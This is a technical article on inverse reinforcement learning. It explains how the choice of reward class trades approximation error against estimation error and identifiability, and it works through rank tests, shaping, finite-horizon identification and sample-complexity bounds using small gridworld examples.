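# How rich a reward class to use in inverse reinforcement learning, and what richness costs in identifiability

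## Reward classes and the three ways a learned reward can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent is trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function that assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. The machine-learning version comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, who wanted to use it to acquire a skill from someone who already has it and to find out what reward a natural system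 optimises.

The reward class is the set of rewards that an inverse reinforcement learning method may choose among, and the user must fix it in advance. A small class may leave out the reward the demonstrator is pursuing. A large class may need more demonstrations than anyone can collect, and may contain many different rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well.

### States, actions and features

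The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for acting that takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s).

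A reward function r(s,a) completes the model, and it is the part that people find hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver weighs following distance, speed, the nearness of the curb and of pedestrians, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Both authors could drive, and neither believed he could state the weights with confidence. Their solution was to describe each state by features, which are numerical properties such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane", and to learn only how much each feature matters:

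r(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a)

The φ's are the features, which the designer supplies, and the θ's are the weights, which the method learns. All the rewards that can be built this way from d given features form a linear reward class of size d. Linearity need not restrict the reward much, because the features can be anything. A designer who gives each state-action pair its own feature gets a linear class that contains every possible r(s,a). Coarser features restrict the reward more. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, so every cell in a block had to have the same reward.

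### What behaviour reveals about a reward

An agent that always takes the best action reveals very little about its reward. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, points out that choice data in general show only that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives, not how the alternatives rank among themselves. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward is a degenerate solution that fits any observed behavior, because it makes every policy optimal.

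Much of the theory therefore assumes a noisier demonstrator. The soft-optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus λ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions. Better actions are more probable, but every action has some probability, and a larger λ means more noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give one reason an agent might behave this way. A boundedly rational traveller, who has limited reasoning ability and sometimes makes mistakes, may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because a mistake on the faster route has worse consequences.

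The soft-optimal policy has an explicit form. Write V(s) for the most that the agent can expect from state s onward, entropy bonus included, and Q(s,a) for the reward of taking a now plus the discounted value of what follows, r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]. Then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]. An observer with enough data knows π, and can know the transition probabilities too. It is tempting to think that V follows from these. Cao and colleagues proved that it does not. For any function v of the state whatsoever, the reward

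r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function. Every choice of v gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly, and no other rewards do. Moving from one of them to another is shaping: a change to the reward, built from an arbitrary function of the state, that leaves the soft-optimal policy as it was in that environment.

The result holds because a reward function has more independent numbers than a policy. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k entries. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state undetermined. Behaviour in a state reflects how the available actions compare, and each comparison combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to, so the two can't be separated from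 observed behaviour alone.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two actions in each, "stay" and "cross", and that γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The demonstrator chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. A reward of zero everywhere explains this behavior, since it makes the agent indifferent. If v is instead 0 in room A and 10 in room B, the formula gives 0 for staying in A, −9 for crossing from A to B, 1 for staying in B and 10 for crossing back, up to a constant added to all four entries, which doesn't affect any choice. This second reward heavily penalizes entering B and strongly rewards leaving it, but its soft-optimal policy also chooses each action with probability 1/2.

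Suppose next that someone locks the door of room B from outside, so that "cross" leaves the agent where it is. The indifferent agent still chooses each action half the time. The other agent still receives 10 for trying the door and 1 for sitting still, and because its future is the same either way, it tries the door more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The two rewards, which produced identical behaviour in the old environment, now produce different behaviour.

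### Approximation error, estimation error and ambiguity

A learned reward can be wrong because the class is too small. If a driver slows down for cyclists and no feature registers cyclists, the method attributes that caution to the features it has, and more footage of the same driver will not fix this. This is called approximation error, and a class that does not contain the true reward is misspecified. The resulting harm can be small. Abbeel and Ng showed that when the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by a residual, their learned policy does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the residual's largest value.

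Finite data cause estimation error. An observer who sees the coin-tossing agent make ten decisions in room A might easily count seven crossings and infer that crossing is worth about 0.85 more than staying, when the true difference is zero. With ten thousand decisions, the typical error would be about 0.02.

Both errors are familiar from statistics. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) splits the excess loss of a fitted function into estimation error, the gap between the fitted function and the best one in the class, and approximation error, the gap between the best one in the class and the best of all. A larger class usually reduces approximation error and increases estimation error. Many people know this trade-off as bias versus variance, although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the two pairs of terms are similar but not identical. The decomposition carries over to inverse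 reinforcement learning, where *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds the mismatch between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learner's. Up to constant factors, this mismatch is at most that of the best reward in the class plus a term that shrinks as the number of trajectories grows.

That bound can fall to zero and leave the reward undetermined, because it measures behaviour. The two rewards in the two-room example produce identical trajectories, so any loss computed from trajectories gives them identical scores. This remaining spread, among rewards in the class that fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations of the same kind, is ambiguity. In a linear class it takes the form of unidentified directions: changes to the feature weights that leave the demonstrated behaviour exactly the same. Shaping is one source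 of them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name another, rewards in states that no policy can reach, and stress that no number of trajectories from that environment helps with either. (Whether a given class has such directions is something one can compute, as a rank test, before collecting any data.)

Econometricians routinely distinguish this problem from sampling error. In Manski's terms, identification concerns what one could conclude from an unlimited sample, and statistical inference concerns how a limited sample weakens those conclusions. He gives the example of someone ignorant of optics who watches people move in front of mirrors. However many times they watch, they could not learn whether the image follows the person or the person follows the image.

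Ambiguity can always be removed by adopting a convention that picks one reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) imposes a normalisation that selects a single reward from all those related by shaping, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets a particular least-squares reconstruction. The estimation problem then has one right answer, and both papers prove finite-sample bounds for it. These bounds are useful, but they concern the distance to the reward that the convention picks, which may not be the demonstrator's.

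Some of the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) induce the same optimal policies in every environment, since they differ only in scale and an added constant. For a soft-optimal agent with a known λ, scale matters because it determines how noisy the agent's choices are, and only the added constant is harmless. So of the n free parameters that Cao and colleagues counted, one is harmless and the other n − 1 may matter.

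### What the reward is for

How much each error matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. The least demanding use is imitation, which means acting as the demonstrator would in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Ambiguity does no harm there. Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, a method that fits its behaviour learns a reward that ranks all policies in that environment exactly as the true reward does. The performance guarantee of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm holds even when the algorithm fails to recover the true reward. Under a linear reward, a policy's value depends only on its discounted total of each feature, so a policy that matches the expert's totals has the same value as the expert's, whatever the weights are. Imitation may not require a reward at all, since behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen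 and Kamgarpour see the advantage of inverse reinforcement learning when a few features capture the reward but the policy is hard to describe.

Transfer is more demanding, because the learned reward has to guide or predict action under different transitions or a different discount factor, as when a robot must handle heavier objects or an economist wants to forecast how people will respond to a new regulation. It is the main argument for learning rewards, since a cloned policy is tied to the environment it came from. But it is also where ambiguity in the reward causes harm. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new transition probabilities differ from the old in even one state, rewards compatible with the same behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions make a difference.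 These are worst-case results for an unrestricted reward class. For a linear class, Villin and colleagues reach the more hopeful conclusion that a reward transfers when the directions that matter in the new environment overlap sufficiently with those that the old one revealed.

The third use is to interpret the reward itself, for example to learn what motivates a mouse or what a person prefers. The weights are then the result, so an error in them matters even if it never changes an action. In the two-room example, the claim that the agent dreads entering B would fit the data perfectly, but the agent might not care which room it is in.

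So the right size of class depends on the use, and the two rooms show why the choice is awkward. If the class contains only rewards that depend on the room and not the action, the only ones that fit the coin-tossing are those that value both rooms equally. This removes the ambiguity, apart from the harmless constant. But if the demonstrator in fact loses reward by entering B and gains it by leaving, the restricted class excludes the true reward. It still reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so no misfit reveals that the learned reward is wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour would call this problem well-specified because they apply the word to behaviour, but the class is misspecified by the definition above, which concerns the reward.

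The obvious remedy for a misspecified class is to enlarge it, but this can make the other two errors worse. More weights generally take more demonstrations to estimate, at a rate now known fairly exactly from theory. Adding features can never remove an unidentified direction that the smaller class already had, and it may introduce new ones. Some features add no ambiguity, while a single badly chosen one can make the weights impossible to recover from any amount of the same data. Whether ambiguity increases therefore depends on which features are added, not on the size d alone.

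## Testing what a reward class leaves undetermined

The test for unidentified directions in a linear reward class needs only the features, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It computes the rank of one matrix, which is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others.

### A rank test for one environment

Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions. A reward is a list of |S||A| numbers, one for each state-action pair. The features are the columns of a matrix Φ, which has one row per pair, so weights θ give the reward Φθ. We assume the features are linearly independent, since otherwise two sets of weights could describe the same reward.

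Shaping fits the same format. It adds v(s) − γ E[v(s')] to the reward, for any function v of the state. The added terms equal a matrix M times the vector of v's values, where M has one row per state-action pair and one column per state. The entry in the row for state s and action a and the column for state z is −γ times the probability of moving from s to z under a, plus 1 if z = s.

Cao and colleagues proved that shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the soft-optimal policy as it was. (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who wrote in 2002.) So a change δ in the weights is invisible in behaviour exactly when

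Φδ = Mv for some v.

These are linear equations in d + |S| unknowns, the entries of δ and of v, and their solutions form a space of dimension d + |S| minus the rank of the combined matrix [Φ, M]. Each δ appears in this space with only one v. If it appeared with two, their difference w would satisfy w(s) = γ E[w(s')] for every state and action. But in the state where w is largest in absolute value, the right-hand side is smaller than the left by at least the factor γ, so w must be zero everywhere. Therefore

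number of unidentified directions = d + |S| − rank[Φ, M].

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives the condition under which this number is zero, including when demonstrators obey safety limits.

Adding a feature raises d by one and either raises the rank by one or leaves it unchanged, so the ambiguity either stays the same or grows by one direction. It grows exactly when the new feature equals some combination of the old features plus shaping, regardless of how many features the class already has.

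However, the matrix has only |S||A| rows, so its rank can't exceed |S||A|, and once d is greater than |S|(|A| − 1), some directions are unidentified whatever the features are. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similar counting limit for a game between a leader and a follower. In practice, d is usually far below the limit. For a 128 by 128 grid with only two actions, the limit is 16,384 features. Ambiguity in a hand-designed class is much more likely to come from one or two features that happen to lie in the wrong span.

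The constant reward always lies in the shaping space, because setting v to 1/(1 − γ) in every state makes the shaping term 1 everywhere. Any class that can express a constant therefore has at least one unidentified direction. A class can express a constant without a separate constant feature if every state has its own indicator feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, because the indicators add up to 1. Dropping one indicator removes this direction, though the direction is harmless. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward carries over to all transition probabilities near the original ones, and to any safety limits, if and only if behaviour determines it up to a constant. In tasks that the agent can end, a bonus for every step before the end is not a constant in this sense. The agent stops receiving it on finishing, so the bonus affects how soon the agent should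 finish.

The test also assumes that λ is known, that the demonstrator can reach every state, and that every action has nonzero probability. If λ is unknown, behaviour determines the weights only up to a common factor. If some states are out of reach, the test should leave out their rows and columns and count only the remaining states in |S|. The entropy bonus guarantees that every action has nonzero probability, but another bonus may not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2, in which a different bonus makes the agent always choose the better action. Lowering the other action's reward by any amount would then leave behaviour unchanged, so the formula would understate the ambiguity.

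### The two rooms again

The two-room example, again with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, is small enough to run the test by hand. The three candidate features are being in room B, crossing in either direction, and staying in room A. The table lists them next to the two columns of M.

| | In B | Crossing | Staying in A | Shaping, column A | Shaping, column B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
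| Cross from A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cross from B | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 |

Start with the class that has only "in B" and "crossing", and change their weights by x and y. For the change to be invisible, each row of the table has to balance:

- 0 = 0.1 v(A)
- y = v(A) − 0.9 v(B)
- x = 0.1 v(B)
- x + y = v(B) − 0.9 v(A)

The top line makes v(A) zero. The next two then give y = −0.9 v(B) and x = 0.1 v(B), which add up to −0.8 v(B), but the last line requires the sum to be v(B). So v(B) must be zero, and x and y are zero as well. The rank is 4, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, and behaviour determines both weights.

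Suppose we add the feature "staying in A" and change its weight by z. The top line becomes z = 0.1 v(A), which no longer forces v(A) to be zero, and the four lines together require only that 1.9 v(A) = 1.8 v(B). Choosing v(A) = 18 and v(B) = 19 gives x = 1.9, y = 18 − 17.1 = 0.9 and z = 1.8, so the unidentified direction is (1.9, 0.9, 1.8). The formula also gives one unidentified direction, since 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. There had to be at least one, because the class now has three features and the ceiling here is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2.

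One can check the direction without linear algebra. It adds 1.8 to the reward for staying in A, 0.9 for crossing from A, 1.9 for staying in B and 2.8 for crossing from B. If the agent is in A, staying adds 1.8 now and 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 later, while crossing adds 0.9 now and 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 later. Both options total 18, and from B both total 19. The addition makes every option in a room better by the same amount, so the agent's choices don't change.

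The third feature changes what one can conclude about a demonstrator that ends up in room B three times out of four, whichever room it starts from. With two features, the only explanation is a weight of about 1.22 on being in B and 0 on crossing. The next room then counts for 0.9 × 1.22 = 1.1, which is the logarithm of 3 and so gives odds of three to one. With the third feature, subtracting 0.64 times the unidentified direction gives weights of 0, −0.58 and −1.16. These describe an agent that sees no value in room B, dislikes crossing, and dislikes staying in A twice as much. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the door works. But if someone again locks the agent into room B, the agent that likes room B tries the door half the time, and the one that dislikes crossing tries it 36 per cent of the time.

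If a reward class passes the rank test, at most one reward in the class fits the behaviour, and that reward need not be the demonstrator's.

Three features were too many for two rooms, but two can be too many as well. This happens with the pair "in B" and "ending in B", where the second feature is 1 for crossing from A and for staying in B. Neither is a multiple of the other, but "in B" minus 0.9 times "ending in B" is 0, −0.9, 0.1 and 1, which is the last column of the table. The same problem arises whenever a reward class includes both a feature of the current state and that feature's expected value one step later, because the feature itself can serve as v. For example, a driver's reward with one weight for the current gap to the car in front and another for the expected gap one step later has an unidentified direction, even though d is only 2.

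### What the reward may depend on

Features are often functions of the state alone, so the reward does not depend on the agent's action. This restriction removes most of the ambiguity in many environments. A shaping term stays inside the class only if v(s) − γ E[v(s')] is the same for every action available in s, which means that those actions must all lead to the same expected v. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only v with this property. In the two rooms, staying and crossing lead to different rooms, so v must be equal in both, and behaviour therefore determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

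For deterministic environments, they reduce this to a condition one can check on a map of the environment. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if both are linked to a third state. Behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down or sideways at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so white squares are linked only to white squares and black only to black. Its moves can't show whether it prefers white squares to black, since it alternates between them whatever it prefers. With an indicator for each square, the rank is 126 and the test gives 64 + 64 − 126 = 2 unidentified directions, one for the constant and one for the difference between the colours. If the piece may also stand still on one square, that square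 is linked to its neighbours and only the constant remains unidentified. Without the restriction to state-only rewards, there would be 64 unidentified directions in either case.

Restricting rewards to depend only on state doesn't help when actions have no effect. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment in which the next state is uniformly random regardless of the action, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent can't steer towards that state, so it chooses its actions uniformly, as it would if all states had the same reward. Its behaviour therefore leaves every direction in the state-only class unidentified.

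A state-only class also has a drawback, because people and animals care about what they do as well as where they end up. A driver may brake gently for its own sake. Some violations of the state-only assumption can be detected from the policy. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a policy only if |S| unknowns solve |S||A| equations, which most policies don't allow. In the two-room example, the agent would have to end up in B with the same probability from either room. The demonstrator that dislikes crossing, with weights of 0, −0.58 and −1.16, meets this requirement by accident, so the equations would not reveal the violation.

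A richer class lets the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and the action. In a single environment this adds only ambiguity, because behaviour depends on the reward only through its average over next states. Skalse and Abate show that knowing the exact value of every policy, which is more than any demonstration reveals, still leaves at least |S||A|(|S| − 1) + |S| − 1 dimensions of the reward undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 369 out of 400. The rank test can be run on features of this kind after each one is averaged over next states.

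Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared a reward class that passes the test with one that fails it in an experiment on a 36-cell grid. The demonstrator could spend only a limited share of its time in each of two rectangles. The small class had a feature for each of the 20 cells on the edge, and the large class had one for every cell. The learner received the demonstrator's exact visiting frequencies, so there was no estimation error, and it reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly with either class. The experimenters then removed the limits on the rectangles. The reward from the small class still led to optimal behaviour, to within numerical precision. The reward from the large class led to behaviour that fell short of the optimal value by 0.0017, a small loss but far larger than before the limits were removed.

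That loss must come from the limits themselves. The large class fails the test partly because its 36 indicators add up to a constant, but this does no harm, and shaping can't have done any here because the transition probabilities stayed the same. A demonstrator that already spends as much time in a rectangle as its limit allows would behave no differently if it liked those cells more, so its behaviour doesn't show how much it likes them. For such a demonstrator, the test needs an extra column next to M for each limit. The small class contained the true reward because that reward lay on the edge of the grid. If the demonstrator had valued a cell in the middle, the small class would have passed the same test but excluded the true reward.

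### Episodes of fixed length

So far the demonstrator has acted indefinitely. If it instead stops after a known number of steps, its behaviour can reveal much more, because its policy changes as the end approaches while its reward stays the same. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the choice probabilities show directly how the rewards of the available actions compare. In the two-room example, the direction (1.9, 0.9, 1.8) would no longer be hidden, because it adds 1.8 for staying in A and 0.9 for crossing, and at the last step no later reward offsets the difference.

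Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, work out the linear algebra for this case. They stack the equations relating policy to reward for every time step and every state the agent can be in at that time, then compute which changes to the reward satisfy all of them with the policy held fixed. If the only such change is adding a constant, behaviour determines the reward up to that constant, which is the most it can ever determine. The computation takes polynomial time, whereas the time needed to check the finite-horizon condition of Cao and colleagues directly grows exponentially with episode length.

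For a linear class, they prove that the rewards which explain the policy are those that do so in the unrestricted problem and also lie in the span of the features. The rank test measures this same intersection. Only the space of invisible changes is different, and the formula still holds if M is replaced by a matrix K whose independent columns span that space, and |S| by the number of those columns. They also point out that if the constant lies outside the span of the features, the reward may be exactly recoverable, including the constant.

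Experiments by Shehab and colleagues show how much difference the last step can make. On a 5 by 5 grid with four actions and episodes of 15 steps, behaviour determined the full set of 100 rewards up to a constant. For a demonstrator with no last step, the same set has 25 unidentified directions, so applying the finite-horizon test to recordings cut from the middle of a long stretch of behaviour would be a mistake. When they removed the option of staying in the same cell, the reward was no longer determined up to a constant, as the chessboard example suggests.

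They then added a wall that forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to walk up the left-hand column first. Rewards along that column became arbitrary, so they assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. In three of the four placements they tried, this determined the reward completely, and in the other it left only the constant undetermined. (If the landmarks stand in opposite corners, for instance, the two distances add up to 8 in every cell.) The agent's walk up the column is no more informative than before, so the rewards inferred there are only as reliable as the assumption that nothing but the landmarks matters.

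Kim and colleagues study fixed-length episodes too, but their condition covers rewards that depend on both state and action, not on state alone, in deterministic environments with a single starting state. There, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so behaviour reveals every trajectory's total up to a shared constant. The reward of each step can be worked out from these totals if the trajectories are varied enough. They prove that, where the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, long enough episodes suffice if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single place where the agent can stand still is enough to make such an environment aperiodic. The chessboard is not aperiodic, because every cycle has an even length. They advise a neuroscientist who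 wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying where it is.

All this assumes that the reward stays the same throughout the episode. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can vary with time, an arbitrary function of state and time replaces v, and the ambiguity returns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study an intermediate case in which the reward changes only occasionally, and give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an explanation with as few changes as possible.

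### Weights that are identified but poorly determined

Two features may differ just enough to pass the rank test and still be almost impossible to tell apart in any realistic set of demonstrations, because rank doesn't measure how much they differ.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper on fast rates gives a way to measure how much information a decision carries about a feature's weight. If the feature is treated as the reward, its advantage for an action is how much more of it the demonstrator would collect from then on by taking that action instead of choosing as usual. The information is the average squared advantage divided by λ², and the same holds for any combination of weights. Shaping has zero advantage for every action, so behaviour can't reveal it. The average is taken over the states the demonstrator visits, so a feature that matters only in a rarely visited state passes the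 rank test, but the demonstrations carry little information about its weight.

For the coin-tossing demonstrator, being in B has an advantage of ±0.45, because an action that leads to B brings half a unit more than average, discounted by 0.9. Crossing has an advantage of ±0.5. In a reward class with these two features, 1,000 decisions give a standard error of about 0.07 on the weight of being in B and slightly less on the weight of crossing.

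We now replace the crossing feature with a near-copy of the earlier troublesome feature. The near-copy counts 1 for ending the step in B plus 0.1 for any crossing. The extra 0.1 is enough to raise the rank to 4, so the class has no unidentified direction. But the standard error on the weight of being in B is now 0.71, ten times as large as before, and bringing it back down would take a hundred times as many decisions. The errors are also negatively correlated. If the estimate for being in B is 0.7 too high, the estimate for the near-copy will tend to be about 0.6 too low, with little effect on the fit. This doesn't matter for imitation, because the two classes can produce exactly the same behaviour, but it does matter to someone who wants to interpret the weights or use them elsewhere.

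Computing the singular values is therefore better than computing only the rank. One first scales the features to comparable size and subtracts from each the part that shaping can reproduce, then computes the singular values of what remains. A zero corresponds to an unidentified direction, and a value close to zero corresponds to a combination of weights that the data will determine poorly. Cao and colleagues recommend a similar check for their own conditions, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. They skip the smallest because it corresponds to the constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions with zero information are the same for every setting of the weights, so one can find them in advance. The sizes of the other values depend on the demonstrator's policy, so before there are data one can only compute them for a few plausible policies.

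The rank alone is also unreliable when the transition probabilities are estimated. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that small perturbations can change the rank. Random noise in M will usually break an exact relation between its columns and the features, so a class that should fail the test tends to appear to pass. The paper's remedy, developed for a test with two demonstrators, is to accept a pass only if the second-smallest eigenvalue is large compared with the error in the estimated probabilities.

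## Counting the demonstrations a larger class needs

A method has to estimate every weight in a reward class from the same demonstrations, so each added feature reduces accuracy somewhat. In their 2026 paper on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculated the size of this reduction for someone who wants to imitate the demonstrator. In the simplest case, every feature reduces accuracy by the same amount.

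### The cost of one more weight

They measure imitation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's. To compute it, one takes a trajectory of the demonstrator, divides the probability that the demonstrator would produce it by the probability that the learner would, takes the logarithm, and averages over the demonstrator's trajectories. Identical behaviour gives zero. With a divergence of 0.02, the probability of any event during a trajectory, such as a collision, differs between the two by at most 10 percentage points. (Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference by the square root of half the divergence.) For a linear reward class,

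expected divergence ≈ divergence of the best reward in the class + d/(2n),

where n is the number of recorded trajectories. This is the bias-variance trade-off in the form it takes here, with the approximation error first and the estimation error second. The value d/(2n) is right for large n if the environment is deterministic and some reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. Otherwise another number, the effective dimension, takes the place of d.

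The second term comes from the shape of the loss that the method minimises. For given weights, the loss is the reward a soft-optimal agent would collect, including the entropy bonus, minus the demonstrator's average reward in the recordings. This loss is convex in the weights. The data affect it only through the demonstrator's average feature totals, and that part of the loss is linear in the weights. Sampling error therefore moves the minimum without changing the loss's curvature at any given weights.

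Let h be the curvature of the loss along one direction in weight space, and let g be the variance across trajectories of the feature total for that direction. Averaging over n trajectories leaves an error in the loss's slope with variance g/n. This moves the minimum by the slope error divided by h, which raises the true loss by h/2 times the square of the move, or g/(2hn) on average. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and nothing else is random, then g = λh, because the feature total varies only through the demonstrator's choices, which also determine the curvature. The loss therefore rises by λ/(2n). Since the loss rises by λ times the increase in divergence, each direction adds 1/(2n) to the divergence, and d directions add d/(2n).

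The curvature cancels out, so a combination of weights that the data determine poorly, like the one the near-copy feature created in the two rooms, adds no more to an imitator's error than any other combination.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant or logarithmic factor, at least in the deterministic case where the class can reproduce the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for any method and large enough n, there are demonstrators for which the squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature, exceeds a constant times λd/n at least half the time. This holds even if the true weights are known beforehand to within a small neighbourhood. The constant in their proof is only about 1/7,000, so the result establishes how the error grows with d and shrinks with n, but the bound is too loose for planning data collection.

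The upper bound holds for independent trajectories of a fixed length, with bounded features and weights. The learner must know the transition probabilities, or be able to simulate them, to compute what a soft-optimal agent could collect. The demonstrator can behave in any way and need not visit every state. Earlier bounds on the same quantity fell only as 1/√n and grew with the square of the episode length.

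The bound requires a minimum number of trajectories, which rises as the smallest curvature falls, so adding a feature that nearly copies another means more trajectories are needed before the bound applies. A second version of the theorem holds for every n but puts an extra factor on the estimation error. That factor grows with 1/λ and with the size of the weights the class allows, so the guarantee is weak for a demonstrator that almost never makes a mistake.

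### How the best size grows with the data

Suppose a designer has four candidate classes with 2, 5, 20 and 50 features, whose approximation errors are 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 and 0 (invented numbers). The table shows each error plus d/(2n).

| Features | Approximation error | Total, n = 50 | Total, n = 1,000 | Total, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.2001 |
| 5 | 0.05 | **0.100** | 0.0525 | 0.0503 |
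| 20 | 0.01 | 0.210 | **0.020** | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.025 | **0.0025** |

The best class has 5 features with 50 trajectories, 20 with 1,000, and 50 with 10,000. The formula behind these results is approximate, and it is least reliable in the lower left of the table, where there are about as many weights as trajectories. For the three smaller classes it is approximate at any n, because they cannot reproduce the behaviour exactly, so their effective dimension may differ from d.

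Adding k features is worthwhile if it reduces the approximation error by more than k/(2n), where n is the number of trajectories. In the example, going from 5 features to 20 adds 15 weights and removes 0.04 of approximation error, so it is worthwhile when n exceeds 15/(2 × 0.04), or about 188. Going from 20 to 50 is worthwhile when n exceeds 1,500.

A class that is too large does little harm when data are plentiful. At 1,000 trajectories, choosing 50 features instead of 20 adds 0.005 to the divergence, while choosing 5 instead of 20 adds 0.0325. At 50 trajectories, too large a class is the worse mistake, since 20 features are about as bad as 2, and 50 are far worse.

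A larger class also needs fewer demonstrations when the trajectories are longer. The divergence for a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps. If each recording were twice as long, with the same misfit at every step, the approximation errors in the table would double. The estimation error would stay at d/(2n), since n counts trajectories, so each larger class would start to have the lower total error at half the number of recordings.

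In practice the designer doesn't know the approximation errors, but can use methods such as structural risk minimisation to choose a class size without them.

### Which features count towards the cost

An unidentified direction costs nothing in imitation, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drop such directions, along which the bowl has no curvature, and count the rest. The three-feature class for the two rooms has one unidentified direction, so it costs as much as a class with two features. (Their theorem concerns episodes of fixed length, but the counting works the same way.)

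If transitions are random, the learner has to drop the unidentified directions explicitly. In a finite sample, the average total of a shaping reward then differs by chance from its expected value. This gives the loss a slope along the unidentified direction but no curvature, so the weights grow until they reach whatever limit the designer has set. Projecting the weights onto the identified directions before computing the loss prevents this.

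Unidentified directions add no estimation error, so there is a limit to how much error a richer class can add. Suppose a deterministic 128 by 128 grid has four actions and every state-action pair has its own feature. The class has 65,536 weights. Shaping accounts for 16,384 unidentified directions, which leaves 49,152, the same as the number of independent action probabilities in a policy for the grid. A theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explains why these numbers match. In a deterministic environment, fitting a reward from a given class is the same problem as fitting a policy by maximum likelihood, with the choice restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class. An unrestricted class therefore allows any policy, and inverse reinforcement learning needs as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning. With the 64 block features that Abbeel and Ng used on a grid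 of this size, the estimation error would be at most 64/(2n), which is 768 times smaller than for the unrestricted class. By this measure, learning a reward saves demonstrations only if the class excludes some rewards.

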